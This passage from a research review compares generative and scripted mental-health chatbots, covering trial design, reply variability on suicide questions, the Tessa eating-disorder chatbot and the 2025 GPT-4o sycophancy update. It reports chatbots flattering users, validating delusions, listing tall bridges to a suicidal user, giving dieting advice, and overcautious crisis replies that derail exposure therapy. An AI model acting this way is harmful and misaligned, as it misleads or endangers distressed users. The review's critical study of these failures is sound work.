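The comparison group probably matters most. Only the two small trials randomly assigned some people to have no chatbot. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the effect of ChatMind on depression was 0.47 compared with no chatbot, where people only filled in questionnaires, and 0.03 compared with ChatGPT. Without the no-chatbot group, the researchers would have reported that a therapy chatbot brought no benefit. The large trials all lack such a group, so they couldn't detect a benefit that comes from talking to a chatbot about anything at all. Luettgau and colleagues provide some evidence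 against a large benefit of this kind, since well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level at follow-up.

The participants differed too. Most people in a representative sample of British adults are not depressed, and scripted chatbots also did very little for depression in the nonclinical samples that Sohn and colleagues reviewed. A scripted CBT program might therefore have done no better than Llama or GPT-4o in these trials.

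Kuta and colleagues also describe their sample as nonclinical, and an effect of 0.44 looks surprisingly large for such a group. But participants' PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points at the start, close to the 5.9 in the first Woebot trial, where many students had serious symptoms. People who respond to an advertisement for a well-being study may be considerably more distressed than the average adult.

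The trials also measured different outcomes. Kirk et al. and Luettgau et al. combined several questionnaires into broad scores, which can hide an improvement in depression alone. Kuta et al. used four measures, and only the PHQ-9 clearly improved. A simple average of ChatGPT's effects on the four is about 0.26, rather than 0.44. An effect of that size would still be easy to detect in a trial of 2,000 people, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole difference in results.

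Finally, the large trials were not designed to treat anyone. Kirk and colleagues gave people topics to discuss but no exercises to practise. Discussing a problem every weekday without learning new ways to handle it may keep it in mind, which might explain why the emotional conversations had slightly worse results than the political ones.

In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI above the human only if they had said they preferred the AI, although an automated check found the AI's replies equally empathic whichever they preferred. Participants rated a five-minute chat, not their symptoms. But if preference has the same effect over longer use, trials that recruit people who already like AI will overstate how much an assistant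 would help patients who would rather talk to a person.

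## How much a generative model's behaviour varies

Each of these trials produced one set of averages for a product that gives different people different replies. Scripted chatbots also vary their replies, but a developer can check everything they might say. For example, a script with ten points where users can go one of three ways, with the branches rejoining each time, has 59,049 routes (3 to the power of 10) but only 30 replies for a clinician to check. Users can still end up on the wrong route, as when the scripted version of Woebot misdescribed almost a third of users' problems. But the same answers at the same point lead to the same reply, so a developer who finds a mistake can reproduce it and fix it for everyone.

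Nobody can read all of a generative chatbot's replies in advance. How much this matters depends on how far the replies vary and why.

### The same question a hundred times

Some of the variation is random, and developers control it with a setting called temperature. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that at temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next token, so its replies hardly change between runs. Higher temperatures produce more variety.

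In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They put each question to each model 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which developers use to build a model into their own products. A classifier sorted the 30,000 replies into those that answered directly and those that refused or deflected, and it agreed with human coders on 96% of a sample.

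Repeating a question usually made little difference. In 263 of the 300 combinations of question, model and route, more than 90 of the 100 replies were of the same type. But the replies varied on some questions where consistency matters a lot. The table shows how many replies out of 100 were direct for two questions. In one, a user who has "exhausted all options" asks whether suicide may be justified. In the other, a user with suicidal thoughts asks for advice.

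| Model | Justified? (API) | Justified? (app) | Advice (API) | Advice (app) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 34 | 100 | 95 |
| Claude | 77 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini | 71 | 52 | 97 | 91 |
| Grok | 94 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama | 0 | 3 | 100 | 90 |

Two people who sent the first question to Gemini's app had about an even chance of getting different types of reply. These numbers measure consistency rather than safety, because a direct reply can be thoughtful and a refusal can leave someone without help. They also understate the variation, because two direct replies can give very different advice.

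### Who is asking, and how

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) audited the treatments that 41 models recommend. The researchers wrote 19 short cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. Each case came with an open request for recommendations or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They ran every combination three times on every model, which produced 35,055 replies. Another model extracted the treatments named in the replies.

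The models gave largely similar recommendations for the best-known therapies. For generalised anxiety, 92.5% of the relevant replies recommended CBT. Recommendations for medication and apps varied more. For a typical condition, the most frequently named drug appeared in 60% of replies and the most frequently named app in 44%.

The advice also depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When asked about medication, they recommended it in 91%, 83% and 79%. Patients were therefore unlikely to hear about the drug unless they asked about medication. However, some of the gap may arise because the clinician versions always named the diagnosis, while most of the others only described symptoms.

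Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*. They sent 2,075 artificial questions to Llama 3.3, and human annotators checked the replies. Important guidance was missing from 13.2% of all replies and from 36.2% of those about crisis and suicidality. The researchers then matched 135 questions that had led to omissions with similar ones that had not. In the questions that led to omissions, the descriptions of the user's situation were harder to read and averaged 21.6 words, compared with 12.9 in the others. This pattern is worrying because people in distress may well write long, tangled messages.

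Details such as the user's age, gender and education made no detectable difference. This doesn't contradict the audit, which rewrote the whole message from another person's point of view and looked at which treatments came up.

A model's response also varies with what the user discloses. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a model acknowledged the risk in its first reply 85% of the time if the user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% of the time if the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. It is hard to see a clinical reason for the lower rate after suicidal thoughts. In one example from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the small model OLMo-3-7B urged a simulated school principal with suicidal thoughts to talk to someone, but validated the harmful plan when the principal presented it as part of a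 spiritual delusion.

### Instructions the user can't see

Grok's API gave direct advice to the user with suicidal thoughts in all 100 runs, while its app did so in none. An app adds a system prompt and often other guardrails, whereas Cantor and colleagues sent their API questions without a system prompt. For the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% of app replies. Someone who tests a model through its API may therefore learn rather little about the app, and vice versa.

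Several researchers have tested the effect of changing only the prompt. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Adding a response protocol developed with clinicians reduced refusals and the share of replies with at least one problem, as judged by another model. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, without telling them how to respond, did not reliably reduce the problems.

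A therapeutic prompt helped much less in a benchmark called *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026). *K-Bench* used 200 simulated conversations, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, to test 125 combinations of model, prompt and settings. In 61 pairs that differed only in the prompt, the therapeutic version raised the risk-handling score in 24 and lowered it in 37. The average change was +0.11 points on a 100-point scale, but only because one small IBM model gained 17.91 points. Without that pair, the average would be about −0.2.

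*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) found a larger difference, but in the opposite direction. With simulated patients, ChatGPT had 362 adverse outcomes with a therapist prompt and 217 without one, so developers can't assume that telling a model to act as a therapist makes it safer. Goel and colleagues' protocol may have worked better because it gave precise instructions for one kind of situation.

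### Long conversations

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 on 50 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. They stopped each conversation when the model crossed a boundary, for example by promising that the patient would be fine or by taking on the role of a doctor. The breach came after an average of 9.21 turns when the patient followed a fixed plan, and after 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies and targeted its weaknesses. The overall breach rates were similar under the two approaches.

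These results don't prove that the models got worse as the conversations went on. If a model has a constant 5% chance of crossing a boundary in each reply, the chance of at least one breach is 5% after one reply, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. The simulated patients were also designed to escalate over time, so later turns were harder. Either way, a test of single replies understates the risk to users of a long conversation.

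Longer conversations can also help, because they give the model more information about the user. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation*, the odds that the model acknowledged risk rose by 62% about every two turns as disclosures accumulated. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found that a dedicated safety system did not perform significantly worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in those of up to 10. However, 18 turns is short compared with months of daily use.

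### What the model remembers

When a model has memory, its replies can depend on conversations from weeks earlier, so two people can send identical messages and get different replies. They may not see why. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave their model summaries of past chats but instructed it not to state directly that it had them.

Memory changes a model's replies, but whether it increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to depend on the model and on what counts as sycophancy. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on requests for personal advice. Six gave significantly more emotional validation with personalisation, but personalised replies were less likely to accept the user's own framing of the problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy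 in LLMs* (2025), a more general study, linked stored user profiles to more agreement with the user, though not in every model.

### A product that changed under its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, including for people who had already been talking to it about their problems. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

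OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Users' approval was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with.

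OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. A 12-week trial of ChatGPT would probably have included at least one of them, so participants who joined early would have received a somewhat different treatment from those who joined late, under the same name.

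Newer versions aren't always more cautious. The 30 suicide questions come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, summarised in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* In that study, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from 2024 all declined the six most dangerous questions. In March 2026, Gemini's app directly answered one of those six in 83 of 100 runs. Google may have changed the model, the app's guardrails or both, and outsiders can't tell which.

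Researchers often can't say exactly which model version they tested. Only five of the 41 models in the audit came with a dated version that researchers could select, and developers can change some of the others without notice. Many studies also leave out details that the researchers know. In *Cloze*, Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026) cite a review of language models in mental health care in which only 57% of studies reported even basic API or temperature settings. Their research platform, also called Cloze, records the model version and prompt for every message.

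### What a trial's average describes

The average result of a generative chatbot trial depends on the participants, the messages they sent, the replies the software happened to generate and the versions running at the time. The average result of a scripted chatbot trial also depends on the participants and their routes through the script, but the possible replies stay fixed unless the developer edits them. If the same people sent the same messages to a generative chatbot a month later, the average result could be different.

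Even an accurate average can hide a serious problem. In an invented example, 99% of a generative chatbot's users improve by 2 points on the PHQ-9 and 1% get worse by 10. The average improvement is

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88

A scripted chatbot that improves every user's score by 1.5 points would look worse in a trial than a generative chatbot that has a higher average improvement but badly harms one user in a hundred.

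A trial could easily miss this. With 106 people in the chatbot group, as in the Therabot trial, there is a 34% chance that none would be among the harmed 1%. If one were, that person would look much like anyone whose depression got worse for unrelated reasons. The spread of scores would hardly reveal the harm either, because the varying effects would raise a standard deviation of 5 points to only about 5.1.

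The generative chatbot has the higher total, with 188 points of improvement per 100 users compared with 150 for the script. But in that total, an extra half-point for each of 20 people cancels out a 10-point decline for one. Few people would notice half a point, while 10 points can take someone from moderate to severe depression. A clinic could therefore reasonably choose the script, even if it fully accepted the averages.

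The example favours the script by assuming that it harms nobody. A script can send a desperate user down the wrong branch, and fixed material can be a poor fit for many people. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, simulated patients given a booklet had 489 adverse outcomes, more than with any of the chatbots tested, including both versions of ChatGPT. A simulation is weak evidence about real booklets, but this one illustrates that predictable treatments can still do harm.

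### When variation is useful

Defenders of generative chatbots can argue that good therapists also vary their approach. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) notes that psychotherapists are expected to respond to the client and the moment. The audit contains some evidence that models do this too. In response to the open question, they named an average of 11.8 treatments across all cases, but 5.0 for a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier and 1.6 for someone under ordinary stress.

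This defence doesn't apply to random variation. If Gemini's app answers the same desperate question directly in half of its runs and deflects it in the other half, the difference has nothing to do with the user.

Systematic variation is harder to judge. In the audit, 25 of the 41 models recommended lisdexamfetamine in all three replies to the clinician and in none of the three to the patient, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Many models that never recommended the drug to patients still rated it as suitable for them when asked to score a list of options. This suggests that their replies to patients left out useful information, but such caution could be the right way to tailor a reply to someone without a diagnosis. The drug is a stimulant and can be dangerous for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, who may describe similar symptoms.

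A trial like Akbulut and colleagues', but in people with depression and with symptoms as the outcome, could help show whether patients do better with tailoring, which reading more replies won't settle. If tailoring works as a treatment, people given the tailored version should improve more, without a larger number getting much worse.

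## Failure modes and rare harms

Scripted and generative chatbots fail in different ways, so a good safety record for one is weak evidence about the other. A scripted chatbot can fail by sending a prewritten reply at the wrong moment, but a generative model can also compose a harmful reply that nobody approved. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa is an unusually useful case because researchers documented its failures when it was scripted, and its operator later added generative replies.

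### When a script gives the wrong reply

Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they debugged Tessa, a chatbot that taught young women to question the ideal of thinness. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 messages. The researchers spent at most 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts for errors.

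Some of the worst errors were misplaced praise. When Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, one answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recall feeling confident. When asked for a small healthy eating goal, a third user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back.

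Tessa had a crisis module, but it responded to keywords suggesting suicide or self-harm, and a plan to stop eating didn't trigger it. A harmless message triggered it when one user described negative talk about their body as "only hurting myself", and Tessa asked whether they had thought about taking their life. The user said no. Tessa then asked if they wanted to stop talking, and the user said no again. The conversation repeated itself for ten more lines until the user wrote "I broke the bot", left, and never returned. Another user typed STOP, confirmed that they wanted no more messages, and immediately got another reminder.

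Chan and colleagues replaced most of the praise with neutral sentences and wrote extra replies for negative answers. They found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user messages they read from March 2020 onwards. Some fixes were partial. The new reply to "Don't eat" no longer praised starvation, but it thanked the user for thinking about the question and didn't address the starvation.

Tessa's AI algorithm only judged whether a message was positive or negative. The "great qualities" reply was a fixed sentence, and Chan and colleagues list the algorithm as part of the fix for that error, not as its cause. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* nonetheless argues that the algorithm meant Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cites the reply as evidence.

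### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

The scripted Tessa did fairly well in a large trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the Tessa group. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were also about twice as high in that group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% interval 1.26 to 3.59). Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how much the women had internalised the thin ideal.

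The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had funded Tessa's development. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that on 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers it would close the line, which had run for more than 20 years, and make more use of Tessa.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

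The program Maxwell used differed from the one in the trial. In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had made what its founder Michiel Rauws called a "systems upgrade", which included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Michigan Public attributes the dieting advice to these added capabilities.

NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the contract. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said the team had scripted every reply because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users.

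NEDA knew that Tessa had given questionable advice. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with fruit. Rauws said this text came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. According to Rauws, NEDA also reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines in early 2023. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Even if Rauws is right, NEDA could have reported a bad answer without realising that a model had composed it. Journalists were unsure too. AI Incident Database's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reproduces a Wired article that still described Tessa as built without generative AI.

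The trial was poor evidence for what NEDA was offering in 2023 because Cass had changed the treatment while keeping the name, and the users had probably changed as well. When Chan and colleagues recruited women for Tessa's prevention program, they excluded those who already seemed to have an eating disorder and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline. NEDA then promoted Tessa while closing that helpline, so people with eating disorders were likely to turn to a program designed for people without them. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could replace the human connection of the helpline.

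### Delusions, stigma and tall bridges

Tessa's dieting advice might have been harmless to many other people, but generative models also make mistakes that would worry almost any clinician. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on GPT-4o, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2. They used a system prompt based on clinical guidelines to help the models perform as well as possible.

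The first experiment measured stigma. The models read 72 short descriptions of people with depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or everyday troubles, then answered 14 questions about each, such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. No model showed stigma towards people with everyday troubles. Every model was always unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. A language model has no family, so this answer is hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a client.

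The second experiment is more relevant to safety. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message had a simple test for the reply. If a user said they knew they were dead, the reply had to tell them they were probably alive. If a user had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, the reply had to avoid naming any. The researchers also placed the messages inside transcripts of real therapy sessions. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its grades closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 100.

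Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models all scored below 80%. The models almost always responded appropriately to mania, and did so about 80% of the time for suicidal thoughts. For delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so only about 45% of the time.

Commercial therapy bots did worse, replying appropriately about 50% of the time overall. Noni, a bot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, said it was sorry about the lost job and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. It told the user who believed they were dead that they seemed to have difficult feelings "after passing away". The scripted Woebot had also missed a hint about jumping off a bridge, but its script contained no reply that listed tall bridges.

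The researchers wrote the messages to expose particular mistakes, so these percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The results for single products are also very imprecise. Noni gave roughly four good replies out of ten, so its score of about 40% has a 95% interval of 12% to 74%. Still, a competent therapist would rarely make these mistakes, and it is worrying that a product on a therapy platform made several of them.

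Well-known apps are not necessarily safe either. Flathers and colleagues cite a May 2026 review by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which concluded that Wysa's free self-help app posed unacceptable risks to young people.

### Too much caution in the wrong place

Suhas and colleagues argue that training models to be more careful, one possible response to these findings, can also cause harm. In their exposure therapy scenarios, the therapist's job is mostly to keep the patient retelling the trauma. When one patient described a past hostage situation, including the sound of sirens, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite responded with directions to obey the authorities on the scene and move somewhere secure if possible. The researchers found 49 cases in which this model treated a memory as a present emergency.

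The scores for therapeutic appropriateness, from 0 to 1, varied widely between the four models:

| Model | Signs of deterioration (175 scenarios) | Imminent risk (6 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.72 or 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.62 | 0.33 or 0.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.61 | 0.33 or 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The last column has two values for three of the models because two tables in the paper report different scores. The paper's claim that performance collapses in the most severe cases relies on six scenarios with these inconsistent scores. The middle column is more reliable, though the models that graded the replies often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52 for appropriateness, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90.

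The study also doesn't establish that safety training caused the failures, since the researchers didn't compare the same model with and without it. In their CBT test, they added statements such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to ordinary exercises and told the models not to mention crisis resources unless the danger was imminent. Sonnet's score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages fell from 0.99 to 0.61, and at least one of the marking models flagged such a message in 31% of Sonnet's replies. In those replies, Sonnet typically acknowledged the statement, completed the exercise and then checked on the user's safety, which many clinicians would probably want it to do.

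No single level of caution seems to suit every setting. A therapist running an exposure session knows that the patient is safe and that someone will see them next week. A general-purpose assistant usually has neither piece of information, so asking about safety may be sensible even if it would spoil the exercise. Scripted programs mostly avoided this problem because few included exposure.

### Have newer models improved?

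Moore and colleagues tested models released in 2024 or earlier, and there is good reason to think that later ones do better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an October 2025 update to GPT-5, for which the company worked with more than 170 clinicians. Clinicians compared the updated model's replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations, and an automated test compared how often the updated model and the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted.

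| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Desired behaviour, August version | Desired behaviour, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are more convincing than the automated scores. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model's replies vary by chance, so some of those cases would have gone better on a second try even without an update. This regression to the mean probably inflates the jump from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also used its own definition of a good reply for both training and grading. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so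 what counts as an undesired reply is partly a matter of opinion.

Even if the 52% reduction is accurate, about half of the undesired replies about suicide remain. It is also unclear how well the improvement holds when a crisis develops slowly. OpenAI estimates that its newest models at the time were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. But Suhas and colleagues cite a test of 27 models on medical questions in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over several turns of pressure from the user. Models with extra medical training were more vulnerable in the same test, so a generative therapy chatbot isn't necessarily safer than the general model it is built on.

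The results from Suhas and colleagues can't be compared directly with those from Moore and colleagues because the scenarios and scoring differ. But the results from Suhas and colleagues show that the choice of model matters a great deal, since Sonnet scored almost twice as high as GPT-OSS-20B on the same 175 scenarios. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests.

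### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these groups at about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users, with some people in more than one group.

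These numbers don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Some people in any population of that size are suicidal or psychotic, and many of them would have been so without a chatbot. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users discuss suicidal plans, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 190 people, more than half of them by mistake, and the estimated rate would be nearly double the true one.

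A more serious gap is that OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT handled these conversations badly. It estimates that the update cut the rate of undesired replies in real use by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it gives no starting rate. Mishandling 1% of the conversations about suicidal plans would affect around 12,000 people a week, while mishandling 0.01% would affect about 120.

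The figure for attachment is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's detector detects signs of attachment in the text but doesn't measure what has happened to the user's friendships or work. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use goes along with dependence and that a friendlier model makes people more attached, but someone can be attached to a chatbot and be no worse off.

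### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

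Florida brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails, in August. It also said it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

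These are allegations, and lawyers choose the cases that best support their side. Even if every transcript is authentic, a lawsuit can't show how common such conversations are or what would have happened to the person without ChatGPT. The same limits apply to a letter state attorneys general sent to AI companies, available from the Iowa Attorney General, which lists reported poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis. But an authentic transcript would prove that a product can give a particular reply, and it may be the first evidence of a rare failure.

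### Why efficacy trials miss rare harms

None of the efficacy trials could have settled whether these allegations are true, partly because of who took part. Moore and colleagues point out that the Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and the trials of Limbic Care and Woebot's generative version also excluded people at risk of suicide. Those exclusions are a reasonable way to protect participants, but they remove the people whom a bad reply is most likely to harm, and those people can still use ChatGPT.

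Many trials also don't look for harm, so the fact that they report none is almost no evidence of safety. Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials in their review reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. Therabot's team was an exception and recorded every time staff stepped in. Suhas and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies of language models that talked to clients. Only 18% of those studies had a way to detect acute risks such as self-harm, and 16% checked the model's output for harmful replies.

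The usual questionnaires would miss some of the harms. The PHQ-9 has one question about thoughts of death or self-harm, but neither it nor the GAD-7 covers delusions, mania or dependence on a chatbot. Someone who becomes convinced they have a special mission might even report a better mood.

Sample size would still be a problem in a trial that measured everything. Suppose that a harm affects a proportion *p* of users. The chance that it affects none of *n* participants is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases:

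(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

In the Therabot trial, 106 people had the chatbot. For any type of harm that none of them suffered, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/106, or 2.8%, which is the upper 95% confidence limit given by the statistical rule of three. At that rate, 28,000 of a million similar users would be harmed. The limit applies only to Therabot as the trial ran it, with staff reading the conversations. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, a trial would need about 3,000 people in the chatbot group and no cases among them.

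Most serious harms also happen to people who don't use a chatbot, so researchers have to show that the rate is higher in the chatbot group. If 0.5% of the control group and 1% of the chatbot group had a psychiatric emergency during a trial, the chatbot would have doubled the risk. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group, or 9,400 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. All the depression trials that Sohn and colleagues pooled had 7,401 people combined.

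## Trial designs for generative systems

Testing whether a generative chatbot works, why it works and whether its next version will work too requires a different control group for each question. Some also require far more participants than most chatbot trials have had.

### What each comparator would settle

| Control group | Question it answers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted chatbot with the same exercises | Does it matter how the program produces its replies? | Researchers may have to write the script themselves |
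| Same model, told only to listen | Do the therapy exercises help? | The model may teach them anyway |
| General-purpose assistant | Is the product better than what people already have? | The assistant can change during the trial |
| Human care | Could the chatbot stand in for a therapist? | The quality of human care varies |
| Life as usual | Is the chatbot better than what people would otherwise do? | Many people will use ChatGPT |

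The most direct test of transfer is a trial that compares a generative chatbot with a scripted one. Campellone and colleagues ran such a trial with Woebot, but it was too small to compare symptoms. Woebot has since left the market, so a new team might have to write its own script. If the team hopes to show the value of generative AI, it could easily write a dull one. Publishing the script before the trial and asking outside clinicians to approve it would reduce this risk.

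A listening control is hard to keep free of CBT because language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. If a user writes that everyone at work hates them, the model may question that thought without being told to. Researchers would have to check the control group's transcripts for therapy as carefully as they check the treatment group's.

A general-purpose assistant is the right control when a trial is meant to help people who already have ChatGPT decide whether to switch to a therapy chatbot. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the group using the therapy chatbot ChatMind. The main analysis of depression slightly favoured ChatMind, but among people who followed the protocol, depression fell slightly more with ChatGPT. Both differences were tiny, but the reversal shows how adherence can affect a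 comparison. Kuta and colleagues suggest that having to use a promo code for ChatMind may have put some people off. If so, the trial was partly a comparison of sign-up processes.

Comparing a chatbot with human care is a demanding test only if the care works, and the group therapy in the Kai trial did not reduce anxiety. Trials can also compare a chatbot with the same chatbot plus a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, held an advisory meeting on generative mental health devices in November 2025. According to its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee thought that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement.

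The main doubt about Therabot is how much of its benefit depends on the staff who reviewed every message. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to chats with or without routine human corrections, while keeping emergency cover for everyone.

### Control groups with ChatGPT on their phones

The committee also felt that waitlists may not be ideal for these studies. They exaggerate benefits, and they no longer guarantee that people go without a chatbot. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help for three weeks. Researchers can't easily check whether people obey such a rule, and in a longer trial it would be hard to justify asking people with depression to give up something they find helpful.

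If some people in the control group use an assistant of their own, the trial measures roughly

observed effect = *d*chatbot − *c* × *d*own

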